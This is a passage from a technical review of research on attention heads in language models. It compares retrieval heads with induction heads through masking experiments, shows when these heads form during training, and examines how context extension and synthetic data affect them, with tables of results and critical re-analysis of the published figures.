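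All gates start at 1. Training adjusts only the gates, using long texts that contain ten random passkeys of 32 words each. It keeps the final hidden states on the recalled passkeys close to those of the original model, while a penalty proportional to the sum of the gates pushes every gate towards zero. A gate stays high only if reducing the head's access to distant text would change those hidden states enough to outweigh the penalty.

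The resulting sets are much larger than Wu and colleagues' 5%. To match full attention on the needle test, Xiao and colleagues kept 25% of heads at full range in a Llama-2 model and 50% in a Llama-3 model. Part of the difference comes from how the models store keys and values. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share one set of keys and values, so the method must keep all four at full range or restrict all four. If 5% of heads needed distant text and were spread at random, about 19% of the groups (1 − 0.95⁴) would contain at least one. Grouping therefore explains some of the increase, but not enough to reach 50%.

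Another likely reason is that during training, a restricted head can attend to only the first 128 tokens and the most recent 256, so a head that regularly reads 1,000 tokens back may also need full attention. DuoAttention's set probably includes many heads that use the middle of the text without copying from it. DuoAttention's results can't show whether retrieval heads are induction heads, partly because repeating a random 32-word passkey is almost entirely an induction task.

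### What happens when induction heads are masked

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) started from induction heads, unlike the comparisons so far, which start from retrieval heads. It tested whether models need induction heads to recall a list in order. Each list had 14 different letters. The prompt showed several lists, each followed by an exact copy, and ended with a new list for the model to copy.

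The task is hard for a head that matches only one letter. If the prompt contains nine earlier lists and their copies, a given letter will already have appeared about ten times, usually followed by a different letter each time. The model has to find the occurrence in the latest list.

Bajaj and colleagues masked either the heads with the highest induction scores or random heads from outside the top 300, and measured how often a recalled letter was followed by the letter that came next in the list.

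| Model | No masking | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With 50 heads masked, the difference is large in both instruction-tuned models and in the base version of Qwen. Masking 100 random heads harms most of the models so much that the comparison is no longer informative.

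A second experiment removed the worked examples. The model read 500 common words in random order, then a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. Masking 100 induction heads in instruction-tuned Mistral reduced the probability of the word that had originally followed it from about 0.04 to 0.014, while masking random heads raised it to 0.069. Llama barely favoured that word even without masking, so masking could have little effect. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that masking induction heads reduced this probability more than masking random heads in 13 of 16 combinations of model and number of heads, but the typical difference was only 0.000035.

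These results show that models use high-scoring induction heads for ordered copying, but they don't show that models need them to retrieve from a long document. The lists fill only a few hundred tokens, and the model doesn't have to match a question to a passage. Bajaj and colleagues didn't measure retrieval scores, so some of the 50 masked heads may also be retrieval heads. Yin and Steinhardt had to correct for a similar overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads.

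The induction scores are also puzzling. Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.31 over all heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. By their formula, the average head would give almost a third of its attention to a single token among more than a thousand. Ma and colleagues' scores for the same model were below 0.2 even for the selected heads. The published numbers may be on a different scale from the formula. If so, the ranking of heads could still be right. The damage from masking suggests that the ranking does pick out heads that matter for copying.

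### A two-way masking test

The scores needed for a better experiment already exist for some models. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran both an induction detector and a retrieval detector on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They were studying a third kind of head, which follows the model's written reasoning while the model writes its answer. They marked the top ten induction heads and top ten retrieval heads on a chart, but did not report how many heads were in both groups or mask either group.

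A direct test would take one model and proceed in four steps:

1. Give every head a retrieval score on the needle test and an induction score on repeated random tokens, with the same distances in both tests.
2. Put the high-scoring heads into three groups: high on retrieval only, high on induction only, and high on both.
3. Mask equal numbers of heads from one group at a time.
4. After each masking, measure how well the model retrieves needles and how well it repeats random tokens.

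Without matched distances, a retrieval head could appear to have a separate mechanism when the real difference is range.

Yin and Steinhardt excluded only the top 2% of heads on the other score, which leaves many heads that are moderately good at both jobs. RazorAttention had to protect the top 14% of induction heads to preserve needle retrieval, so a retrieval-only group should probably exclude at least that many. If few retrieval heads remain, that would support the view that retrieval heads are induction heads.

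The earlier masking studies suggest other precautions. Bajaj and colleagues' results with 100 heads show that the groups must be small enough for random masking to do little harm. HeadMem's two critical heads in layer 8 show why the comparison needs more than one random set, drawn from the same layers as the heads being tested. Replacing a head's output with its average is also safer than setting it to zero, because zeros can give later layers inputs that never occur in normal use. Yin and Steinhardt used averages for this reason.

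| Result of masking | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the heads high on both scores matter, and they matter for both tasks | Retrieval and exact copying use the same heads |
| Each single-score group harms only its own task | The two kinds of head work separately |
| Induction-only heads harm both tasks, and retrieval-only heads harm only needle retrieval | Retrieval adds a search step to ordinary induction |
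| No group does much harm alone | Other heads can take over, so the groups must be masked together |

Another test could separate finding the needle from copying it. After masking the retrieval-only heads, the experimenter could start the model's answer with the needle's first three or four words and let the model continue. If the model completed the sentence correctly, the masked heads were needed to find the passage, and the remaining heads could copy it by induction. If it still failed, the masked heads were also doing some of the copying.

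## Do retrieval heads do more than copy?

Induction continues text that has occurred before. If retrieval heads did only that, masking them would harm only tasks in which the model quotes its input. Wu and colleagues tested this mainly on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They masked the 50 or 100 heads with the highest retrieval scores and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. Only 3% to 6% of a model's heads count as retrieval heads, so the set of 100 includes dozens that rarely copy.

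### Reasoning written out in steps

Three of the tests involve reasoning or knowledge. GSM8K has maths word problems for schoolchildren, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and MuSiQue has questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. Wu and colleagues ran each test twice, once letting the model write out its reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought) and once asking for the answer alone. The MuSiQue scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

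| Test | No masking | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning written out | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, reasoning written out | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MuSiQue, reasoning written out | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
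| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 12.5 |

With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model solves almost no GSM8K problems, but masking random heads also does a lot of harm. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowers the score by 23.0 points, while masking 50 random heads lowers it by 10.7. With 100 heads masked, the drops are 43.1 and 23.8 points. The harm specific to retrieval heads is therefore about 12 points with 50 masked and 19 with 100. Random masking did far less damage on the needle test. A maths solution is probably more fragile because one wrong step spoils the answer.

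Without its retrieval heads, the model still scores at least 54% on MMLU when it answers directly, but when it writes out its reasoning, it falls to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four choices. Wu and colleagues explain that direct answers draw on knowledge stored in the model's feed-forward layers. But the model still has to read the question and the four options, so it can evidently use a short input without these heads.

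The other two tests add little to this contrast. GSM8K scores without written reasoning are already so low that masking could hardly reduce them. On MuSiQue, written reasoning lowered even the unmasked model's score, and masking the retrieval heads lowered scores by at most 2.6 points under either prompt. With the answer-only prompt, masking random heads lowered the score slightly more than masking retrieval heads.

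Written reasoning depends on copying because each step reuses numbers from the question or from earlier steps. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, someone buys three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42. A written solution has to copy each price into its own line and then copy the three subtotals into the final sum. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model priced the pants at $22, left out the shoes and arrived at $125 instead of $243. It also copied the price of the shorts correctly but multiplied it wrongly, giving $59.10 for three pairs. Either at least some of the masked heads contribute to more than copying, or the damage from masking them spread to the arithmetic.

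Strict induction would not be enough to copy the right price, because the dollar sign occurs three times in the question, each time before a different number. The head would also have to use the word "shorts". The GSM8K results are thus evidence that retrieval heads look up a nearby value by its description and copy it unchanged.

### Answering questions and paraphrasing

Wu and colleagues' clearest result outside the needle test comes from questions about news. They took paragraphs from recent articles, so that the model could not know the answers already, and had GPT-4 write questions and answers about them. The model's word-overlap score was 55.7 with no masking. Masking 50 and 100 retrieval heads lowered it to 47.5 and 32.3, while masking random heads left it at 56.7 and 55.4. (The paper gives the reductions as 9.2% and 23.1%. These are the gaps, in points, between retrieval masking and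 random masking; compared with the unmasked model the losses are 8.2 and 23.4 points.)

Masking random heads does little harm in this test, so general damage to the model cannot explain the loss. The questions don't have to repeat the article's wording, which makes the task harder than finding a needle. But the answers consist largely of the article's words, so the model would need these heads just as much if they only copied.

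Paraphrasing involves less of that copying. Wu and colleagues give two examples, without scores. In one, the model paraphrases a sentence about Virelia's Crescent Lake, an invented place whose waters heal wounds and reflect the stars by day. With 100 random heads masked, the model replaced "crystal-clear" with "limpid" but kept the lake's name and the whole phrase about the constellations. With 100 retrieval heads masked, it wrote about a waterfall at "Vire's Crest" and left out both the healing and the stars.

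A good paraphrase has to copy invented names, and this one also copied a seven-word phrase, so some of the failure is a failure to copy. The meaning may have been lost because the 100 masked heads include some of Feucht and colleagues' concept heads, which carry whole words and their meanings and would be needed for a paraphrase. But masking that many heads also damages the model's writing. When asked about an invented desert, the masked model produced a barely coherent sentence about gnomes. Two examples are too few to tell whether the loss of meaning is separate from this general damage.

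### Heads chosen by attention from the question

A detector that rewards copying is a poor way to find heads that do something else. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* therefore scores a head by how much attention the question gives to the passage that answers it. For a question with |q| tokens,

score(h) = (1/|q|) Σ a(t, n), summed over question tokens t and tokens n of the relevant passages

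and the researchers average this over a set of examples. If each question token gives 5% of its attention to the relevant passage, the head scores 0.05. The model never writes an answer, so the score does not depend on copying. The method needs only examples with the relevant passage marked, and 70 questions about long chat histories, from a test called LongMemEval, were enough to find the heads.

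The researchers then used the heads to search for relevant passages. They put many passages into the input, followed by the question, and ranked the passages by the attention each received from 16 heads (32 in the largest model). Some passages attract attention whatever the question, so the researchers subtracted the attention each passage received when "N/A" replaced the question.

One use for this is re-ranking, where a slower method improves the order of passages found by a fast search. The next table shows average scores on 11 datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tests. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. In "written ranking", the model reads small groups of passages and writes out their order.

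| Model | BM25 | Written ranking | Attention of all heads | Query-focused heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.4 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 50.1 |

Choosing heads adds only 1.2 to 3.0 points over using the attention of all heads, and in the largest model the written ranking is better. Selection matters more in long inputs. On LongMemEval, whose histories run to around 100,000 tokens, the ten passages ranked highest by the query-focused heads of Llama-3.1-70B contained 88.3% of the relevant ones, compared with 58.2% when all heads were used. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 91.8% and 85.3%.

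Better passages also led to better answers. In CLIPPER, a second long-context test, models judge whether claims about a book are true. Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 with the full text and 74.1 with only the five passages that its query-focused heads ranked highest. These heads had been identified using the chat-history questions, so they were also useful on a different task. Llama-3.1-8B also improved by more than 10% on both tests. The 3B model did not improve on CLIPPER, scoring 25.2 with the full text and 24.4 with five passages.

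These results show that some heads pick out relevant passages before the model starts its answer, but not that the heads can recognise relevance without shared words. BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the query, finds 67.5% of the relevant passages on LongMemEval and 83.7% on CLIPPER when selecting the same number of passages, so a token-matching head would have plenty of repeated wording to use.

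### Heads that change from step to step

To give an answer that combines several facts, a model needs different passages at different points. Lin and colleagues found on the needle test that the heads that copy change from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sets of heads active at two consecutive tokens had a Jaccard similarity of 0.28. If each set had 13 heads, which is about the average, the two would share five or six.

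To study reasoning, Lin and colleagues dropped the copying rule and used HotpotQA, a test whose questions require two or more facts from the input. At each step they measured

score = attention to the supporting facts / attention to all text except the first tokens and the most recent ones

A head can score highly here while the model writes a word that appears nowhere in the facts. Different heads scored highly at different stages of an answer. Masking each step's highest-scoring heads lowered answer quality far more than masking the same number of generally high-scoring heads or random ones. As on the needle test, this comparison favours the heads picked at each step, because they were chosen after the fact.

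Lin and colleagues also argue that the model plans its retrieval in advance. They compared the model's final vector at one step with the copying activity of all heads at that step and later ones, using canonical correlation, which finds the combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. On the needle test, the strongest correlation was 0.966 for the same step, 0.931 for the next and 0.915 for the one after.

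The final vector could predict the heads' scores without any planning. It determines the next token, and a head counts as copying only if that token comes from the needle, so a strong correlation within one step is almost guaranteed. Needle tokens also come in long runs, so a vector that indicated only that the model was in the middle of quoting would predict copying for the next several steps too. On HotpotQA, where the score does not require copying, a small network trained on the final vector explained 72% to 81% of the variation in the heads' scores at the same step. This is better evidence that the vector reflects where the heads are attending, although the vector is computed after the heads have acted.

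### Improving models through their retrieval heads

If retrieval heads serve broader tasks, methods that act on them should help with more than quotation. Lin and colleagues tested one such method during generation. Their system normally hides the document from the model. When the model seems to need information, the system finds where five heads attend, reveals the text around those positions, and has the model generate the token again. The small trained network predicts which five heads to use at each step. The next table gives word-overlap scores on HotpotQA, multiplied by 100.

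| Model | Heads predicted at each step | Fixed retrieval heads | Fixed random heads | No document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.9 | 53.9 | 30.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.8 | 34.3 | 28.0 | 29.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.4 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.9 | 25.1 | 11.1 | 23.3 |

In four of the five models, retrieval heads find much more useful text than random heads do, but in Llama-2-13B, random heads are almost as good. Choosing new heads at every step gives a clear gain only in Llama-3.1-8B and makes Llama-3.2-3B worse, so a fixed list is usually adequate for this purpose.

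With RetMask, Ma and Okazaki instead trained models by direct preference optimisation on pairs of their own answers, with the normal answer as the preferred one and the answer written with the retrieval heads masked as the rejected one. The training data came from about 294,000 user requests. The requests average only 64 tokens and the answers 495, yet the training improved performance on long inputs. Llama-3.1-8B's score on HELMET, a collection of seven kinds of long-context task, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

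Masking random heads to produce the rejected answers raised the score to 47.04, so about 0.6 points of the 2.28-point gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads.

| Task at 128,000 tokens | Before training | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of planted facts | 95.13 | 96.38 | 95.44 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 58.58 | 59.29 | 59.71 |
| Writing with citations | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.25 |
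| Re-ranking passages | 13.73 | 10.79 | 18.16 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.80 | 83.52 | 84.92 |
| Questions about long documents | 42.69 | 41.32 | 43.84 |
| Summarising | 27.81 | 34.10 | 33.45 |

Almost two-thirds of RetMask's advantage over random masking comes from re-ranking, a task that requires the model to judge which passages are relevant. Recall of planted facts, the task closest to the needle test, hardly changed, but it was already near its maximum. The pattern still fits the idea that retrieval heads also help judge relevance. The evidence is indirect, though, because the preference training applies to the whole model and could have improved these tasks through other heads or layers.

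The gains are smaller in other models. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.89 points at 128,000 tokens with RetMask and by 1.13 with random masking. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 1.78 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.59 at 64,000, while masking only non-retrieval heads made it worse. Ma and Okazaki attribute the differences to how strongly each model concentrates retrieval in a few heads. The gain also depends on the amount of training data. With about 10,000 examples, Llama gained only 0.49 points at 128,000 tokens.

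### Evidence that shares no words with the question

The strongest evidence against plain induction would be a head that finds a passage sharing no wording with the question. The NoLiMa benchmark tests this with needles related to the question only by association. For example, the needle might say that someone lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris.

Ma and colleagues ran HeadMem on NoLiMa with Llama-3.1-8B. Given only the question, HeadMem's 16 heads select 2,048 tokens of the document, and the model receives no other part of it. The table shows the final-answer score and, in brackets, the share of cases in which the selected tokens included the needle. The "dense retriever" is a separate search system trained to compare meanings.

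| Method | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeadMem, 16 heads | 34.8 (73.1%) | 17.9 (35.5%) | 5.5 (7.9%) |
| HeadMem, top two heads | 16.6 (36.6%) | 5.9 (11.4%) | 1.7 (1.7%) |
| HeadMem combined with BM25 | 21.4 (45.5%) | 8.3 (13.4%) | 0.0 (1.0%) |
| BM25 | 9.0 (16.2%) | 0.3 (0%) | 0.3 (0.7%) |
| Dense retriever | 20.7 (36.2%) | 9.3 (15.5%) | 4.8 (6.2%) |
| Model reading the document itself | 31.7 (100%) | 15.5 (100%) | 1.4 (80%) |

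At 8,000 tokens the selection covers about a quarter of the document, so a random choice would include the needle at most about a quarter of the time. The 16 heads find it almost three times as often. Word matching does worse than chance, presumably because the question's words occur in other parts of the text. Adding BM25 to HeadMem makes it worse at every length, although it helps on Ma and colleagues' main tests, where words do overlap. So these heads don't find the needle on NoLiMa by matching identical words.

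The two highest-ranked heads, both in layer 2, show the clearest signs of induction. They find the needle only half as often as the full set at 8,000 tokens, and at 128,000 tokens they are no better than chance. The association must therefore come mainly from the other 14 heads, most of which are in later layers, where a token's vector can hold more than the token's identity.

This ability weakens quickly as the document grows. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of needles found and the answer score both halve. By contrast, on Ma and colleagues' development questions, most of which share words with their evidence, HeadMem selected about 80% of the answers at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. These results fit Oskin's finding that retrieval by description works at short range, but long-range retrieval depends mostly on shared words.

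Some of the success may also come from heads that attend to the needle whatever the question, simply because it is an odd sentence in its surroundings. To check this in their main tests, Ma and colleagues counted how often the selection made for an unrelated question also contained the needle. On questions about real paragraphs from 32,000-token inputs, the selection contained the answer 69% to 100% of the time for the right question and 21% to 24% of the time for unrelated ones. In one of the needle tasks, both figures were 100%, because all the needles followed the same template. Ma and colleagues report no such control for their NoLiMa results.

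The NoLiMa scores also seem to contradict a claim in the same paper, that the detected heads "miss evidence that shares no token with the question". The evidence for that claim comes from other tasks, chiefly one called variable tracking. Suppose a document contains "X1 = 4821", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" in widely separated places, and the question asks which variables equal 4821. The question shares the number with the first statement, but nothing in its wording or meaning points to the third. With chains of five statements, HeadMem never selected all five. At 128,000 tokens it scored 35.8, and when Ma and colleagues added the missing statements to its selection, the score rose to 98.8.

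The statement therefore holds for chained evidence but is too broad for evidence connected directly to the question by an association. Even for chains, the limitation comes partly from reading the question alone. Ma and colleagues also let the model read the document and question together, and chose 16 heads by how much they attended to the answer from the end of the prompt. Those heads' attention selected about 80% of the chained variables at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, compared with 41% and 51% for HeadMem. By the time the model reaches the question, earlier layers may already have added "4821" to the vector at "X3". A head that then attends to X3 could still be matching a repeated token that other heads had copied there.

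## When the heads form in training

If the same heads do both retrieval and induction, the two abilities should appear together in training, but if retrieval heads develop from induction heads, induction should appear first. Researchers can check this by testing checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Several studies agree on when induction heads form, but the one long series of measurements on retrieval heads starts too late to show when they first appear.

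### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. For their large models, this was perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training. The models also became much better at using their context during this period. The researchers measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and more than three-quarters of the final difference arose during the period. The timing is less certain for the large models, which had only 15 checkpoints each.

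When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it, the jump in context use came earlier in deeper models and also appeared in models with a single attention layer, which otherwise never show it. This change does what a previous-token head normally does, so the usual delay seems to reflect the time a model needs to build the two-step circuit.

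*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) found similar timing in two small Pythia models, using 22 checkpoints of each. Previous-token and induction heads formed abruptly between 1 and 4 billion tokens. The heads changed only slowly over the rest of training, up to 300 billion tokens.

The exact date depends on how much text the model reads at each training step. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N at which induction scores begin to rise:

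N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Here B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is their length in tokens. Predicted and observed formation times correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The training text must also contain enough repetition. When only 30% of the training sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens, no induction heads formed within a billion tokens.

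### Retrieval heads in the OLMo-2 checkpoints

Bayram ran a retrieval detector on 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, taken between 84 billion and 3,859 billion training tokens. The model had about 100 retrieval heads until 2,014 billion tokens. The number then rose steeply and mostly stayed between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads are "absent at initialisation" and form abruptly late in pretraining.

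The measurements can't show that the heads were absent at the start, because the earliest checkpoint already has about 100 of them. That checkpoint also comes long after induction heads would have formed. OLMo-2 was trained on about 4.2 million tokens per step, in 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. For that batch size and sequence length, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form after about 1.1 billion tokens. The first checkpoint comes after nearly 80 times as many.

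Even a slow change from induction heads into retrieval heads could have finished by then. The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied appeared about 34 billion tokens into Pythia's training. If retrieval heads developed on the same schedule, OLMo-2 would have had them well before 84 billion tokens. The first checkpoint therefore can't show whether retrieval heads developed from induction heads or formed at the same time as them.

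Small models acquire retrieval heads after training on far fewer than two trillion tokens. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. These models had four to eight retrieval heads on average, depending on the design, as measured by Wu and colleagues' copying score and threshold.

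| Event | Models | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form | Olsson and colleagues' transformers | 2.5 to 5 billion |
| Induction heads form | Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters | 1 to 4 billion |
| Function-vector heads appear | Pythia | about 34 billion |
| First retrieval measurement, about 100 heads | OLMo-2-7B | 84 billion |
| First retrieval measurement, 4 to 8 heads | 0.6-billion-parameter models | 100 billion |
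| Number of retrieval heads rises to 300 or more | OLMo-2-7B | about 2,014 billion |

The late rise in OLMo-2 is also hard to interpret. Bayram counts only 81 to 87 retrieval heads in the finished model, using the same threshold and, according to the method description, the same procedure. That is less than a third of the count in the late checkpoints and slightly below the count in the earliest one.

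The paper does not explain this gap. A table in the paper lists input length and other settings as reasons its head counts differ, but it leaves out the checkpoint run. The gap may arise because all 45 checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, while the released model also went through a shorter second stage on different data. Running the detector on the last checkpoint and the released model side by side would show whether the second stage removed about 200 heads from the count or the two runs differed in some other way.

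The count also fell to 112 at step 700,000, though the checkpoints before and after it had 300 to 400 retrieval heads. Many heads probably scored close to the threshold of 0.1, so a small change in the model moved them across it together. Hundreds of heads are unlikely to have lost an ability and regained it so quickly. The average size of the model's query weights fell as the number of retrieval heads rose (a correlation of −0.75), so the rise may be part of a broader change in the network.

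Bayram describes the rise as an observation from a single training run, and it may depend on that run's data and learning rate. The rise may also have been less sudden than it looks, because the checkpoints are about 84 billion tokens apart, more than 30 times the width of the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

The OLMo-2 results show at most that more heads became involved in retrieval late in training, many of them perhaps only weakly. They don't show that the ability to retrieve began late, because about 87 heads were enough for perfect accuracy on Bayram's needle test in the finished model, and the earliest checkpoint had at least that many. However, Bayram reports no accuracy for the checkpoints.

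Pythia's public checkpoints would be better for finding when retrieval starts, because they include the untrained model and are closely spaced around the induction window. Researchers could run a short needle test and an induction test on each checkpoint and track individual heads across checkpoints.

### Training on longer inputs

Wu and colleagues found a high correlation between Llama-2-7B and its context-extended version, and inferred that extension reuses existing heads. Later studies have tracked retrieval heads during extension.

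After pretraining, Tokui and colleagues trained their models on another 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144 tokens. They compared three designs that divide the same number of attention parameters into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. Only a quarter of the layers could attend to the whole input, so the team looked for retrieval heads there. The table gives averages over three training runs.

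| Width of each head | Heads that can attend to the whole input | Retrieval heads before long training | Retrieval heads after | Heads in both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 24 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Nearly every head that retrieved before the long-context training still did so afterwards. This is more direct evidence than a correlation over all heads, because most heads do not retrieve. But in the narrow-head design, the training also brought three of the seven final retrieval heads over the threshold.

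Tokui and colleagues then repeated the long training with every query, key, value and output matrix frozen, so only the rest of the model could learn. They measured how much the average RULER score changed on inputs of 4,096 to 262,144 tokens.

| Width of each head | Gain with attention matrices frozen | Further gain when they can change |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.01 | 2.19 |
| 256 | 3.97 | 1.85 |
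| 512 | 7.35 | 2.32 |

With the widest heads, about three-quarters of the improvement came without any change to the attention matrices, which determine what a head matches and copies. The embeddings and feed-forward layers must have learned to give the existing heads better inputs, which would be a strong form of reuse. But with heads of width 128, the usual width in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in which researchers have studied retrieval heads, the whole improvement depended on changing the attention matrices. The models in this experiment are also all much smaller than the ones Wu and colleagues tested.

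Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, studied a much larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. The researchers extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on another 200 billion tokens. The number of retrieval heads rose, and so did the average score of the heads that already counted as retrieval heads at the start.

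They also compared the 30 strongest retrieval heads at successive checkpoints.

| Training interval (billions of tokens) | Top heads in common | Rank correlation over all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 24 of 30 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 | 29 of 30 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 | 28 of 30 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 | 28 of 30 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |

Two random sets of 30 heads from this model would have about one head in common. Liang and colleagues conclude that initial pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve, and that later training strengthens them. But their table compares only neighbouring checkpoints, and replacements could add up from one to the next. If every replacement removed a different original head, the first and last lists would share only 17 of 30 heads. The model could also already process 32,000 tokens at the start, so its heads may have changed more during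 earlier training.

Liang and colleagues put the correct answer into the input and measured attention while the model read it. This improves on the original retrieval score because a rising score can't simply mean that the model gives the right answer more often. But in the example they print, the answer restates the question before copying the needle, which suits ordinary induction. If their other test items work the same way, the rising scores could reflect induction heads that match over longer distances. Measuring induction scores would have tested this, but they did not do so.

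Retrieval scores are a less reliable sign of how far training has progressed. Liang and colleagues found that the average score of the initial retrieval heads correlated with performance on three long-context tests, at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.62. However, they calculated these correlations from only six checkpoints, and the 0.62 correlation is not statistically significant. Any two quantities that rise during training will also tend to correlate.

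*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) identified ten retrieval heads at the start of training and tracked them throughout. Their average copying score rose quickly, and the number of heads above the threshold grew to 13 or 14. Both measures then levelled off while the model's performance on long inputs kept improving. The later gains must have come from changes that the copying score doesn't capture, such as better use of the retrieved text.

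Scores on the needle test level off even earlier. Hunyuan-A13B scored nearly perfectly after 20 billion tokens, but the probability it gave to the correct answer kept rising until about 150 billion.

### Learning from synthetic documents

Developers often train a model on synthetic documents to extend its context, because long texts with suitable questions are scarce. If extension mainly adapts existing retrieval heads, synthetic and real documents should train largely the same ones. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) tested this in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* by extending Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. They trained only the attention heads, on 400 to 1,400 examples per task.

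For each task, they compared real data with several synthetic versions. Some replaced real names with four-character codes, and some replaced the surrounding text with repeated filler sentences. The most artificial version, called symbolic, contained no natural language. For MuSiQue's multi-fact questions, it consisted of coded dictionaries in which each entry led to the next.

Zhao and colleagues counted any head with a retrieval score above zero, a much looser rule than the usual threshold of 0.1. The table shows the results for Llama-3 on MuSiQue. The final column gives word overlap with the correct answers on the real task.

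| Training data | Retrieval heads | Share of these also found with real data | Share of the 129 real-data heads found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 129 | 100% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Real names, filler text | 112 | 76% | 66% | 0.41 |
| Real names, generated text | 94 | 81% | 59% | 0.37 |
| Coded names, filler text | 74 | 82% | 47% | 0.34 |
| Symbolic | 100 | 87% | 67% | 0.32 |
| Coded names, generated text | 67 | 87% | 45% | 0.29 |

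A randomly chosen head would be on the real-data list only 13% of the time, so the overlap is large. It is more striking because Zhao and colleagues tested each model on its own kind of data, and the difference in test text alone could have made the lists differ, even if training had changed the same heads.

Zhao and colleagues also report that models did better on the real task when training on synthetic data had given them more of the real-data heads. But their correlations include the model trained on real data, which has all the real-data heads by definition and also scores highest. The third column below gives the correlation for Llama-3 without that model, recalculated from the published figures.

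| Task | Llama-3, as reported | Llama-3, without the real-data model | Mistral, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one relevant document | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| MuSiQue | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Citing the documents that support a statement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The individual figures for Mistral on MuSiQue give a correlation of about 0.85 instead of 0.40, so either those figures or the 0.40 is wrong. Each correlation is based on only five to nine models. Overlap predicted performance well on the citation task and moderately well on MuSiQue, but not on questions with one relevant document. On those questions, the synthetic version that found the most real-data heads (80%) scored only 0.49, while training only on real questions beginning with "who" found 63% of the heads and scored 0.65.

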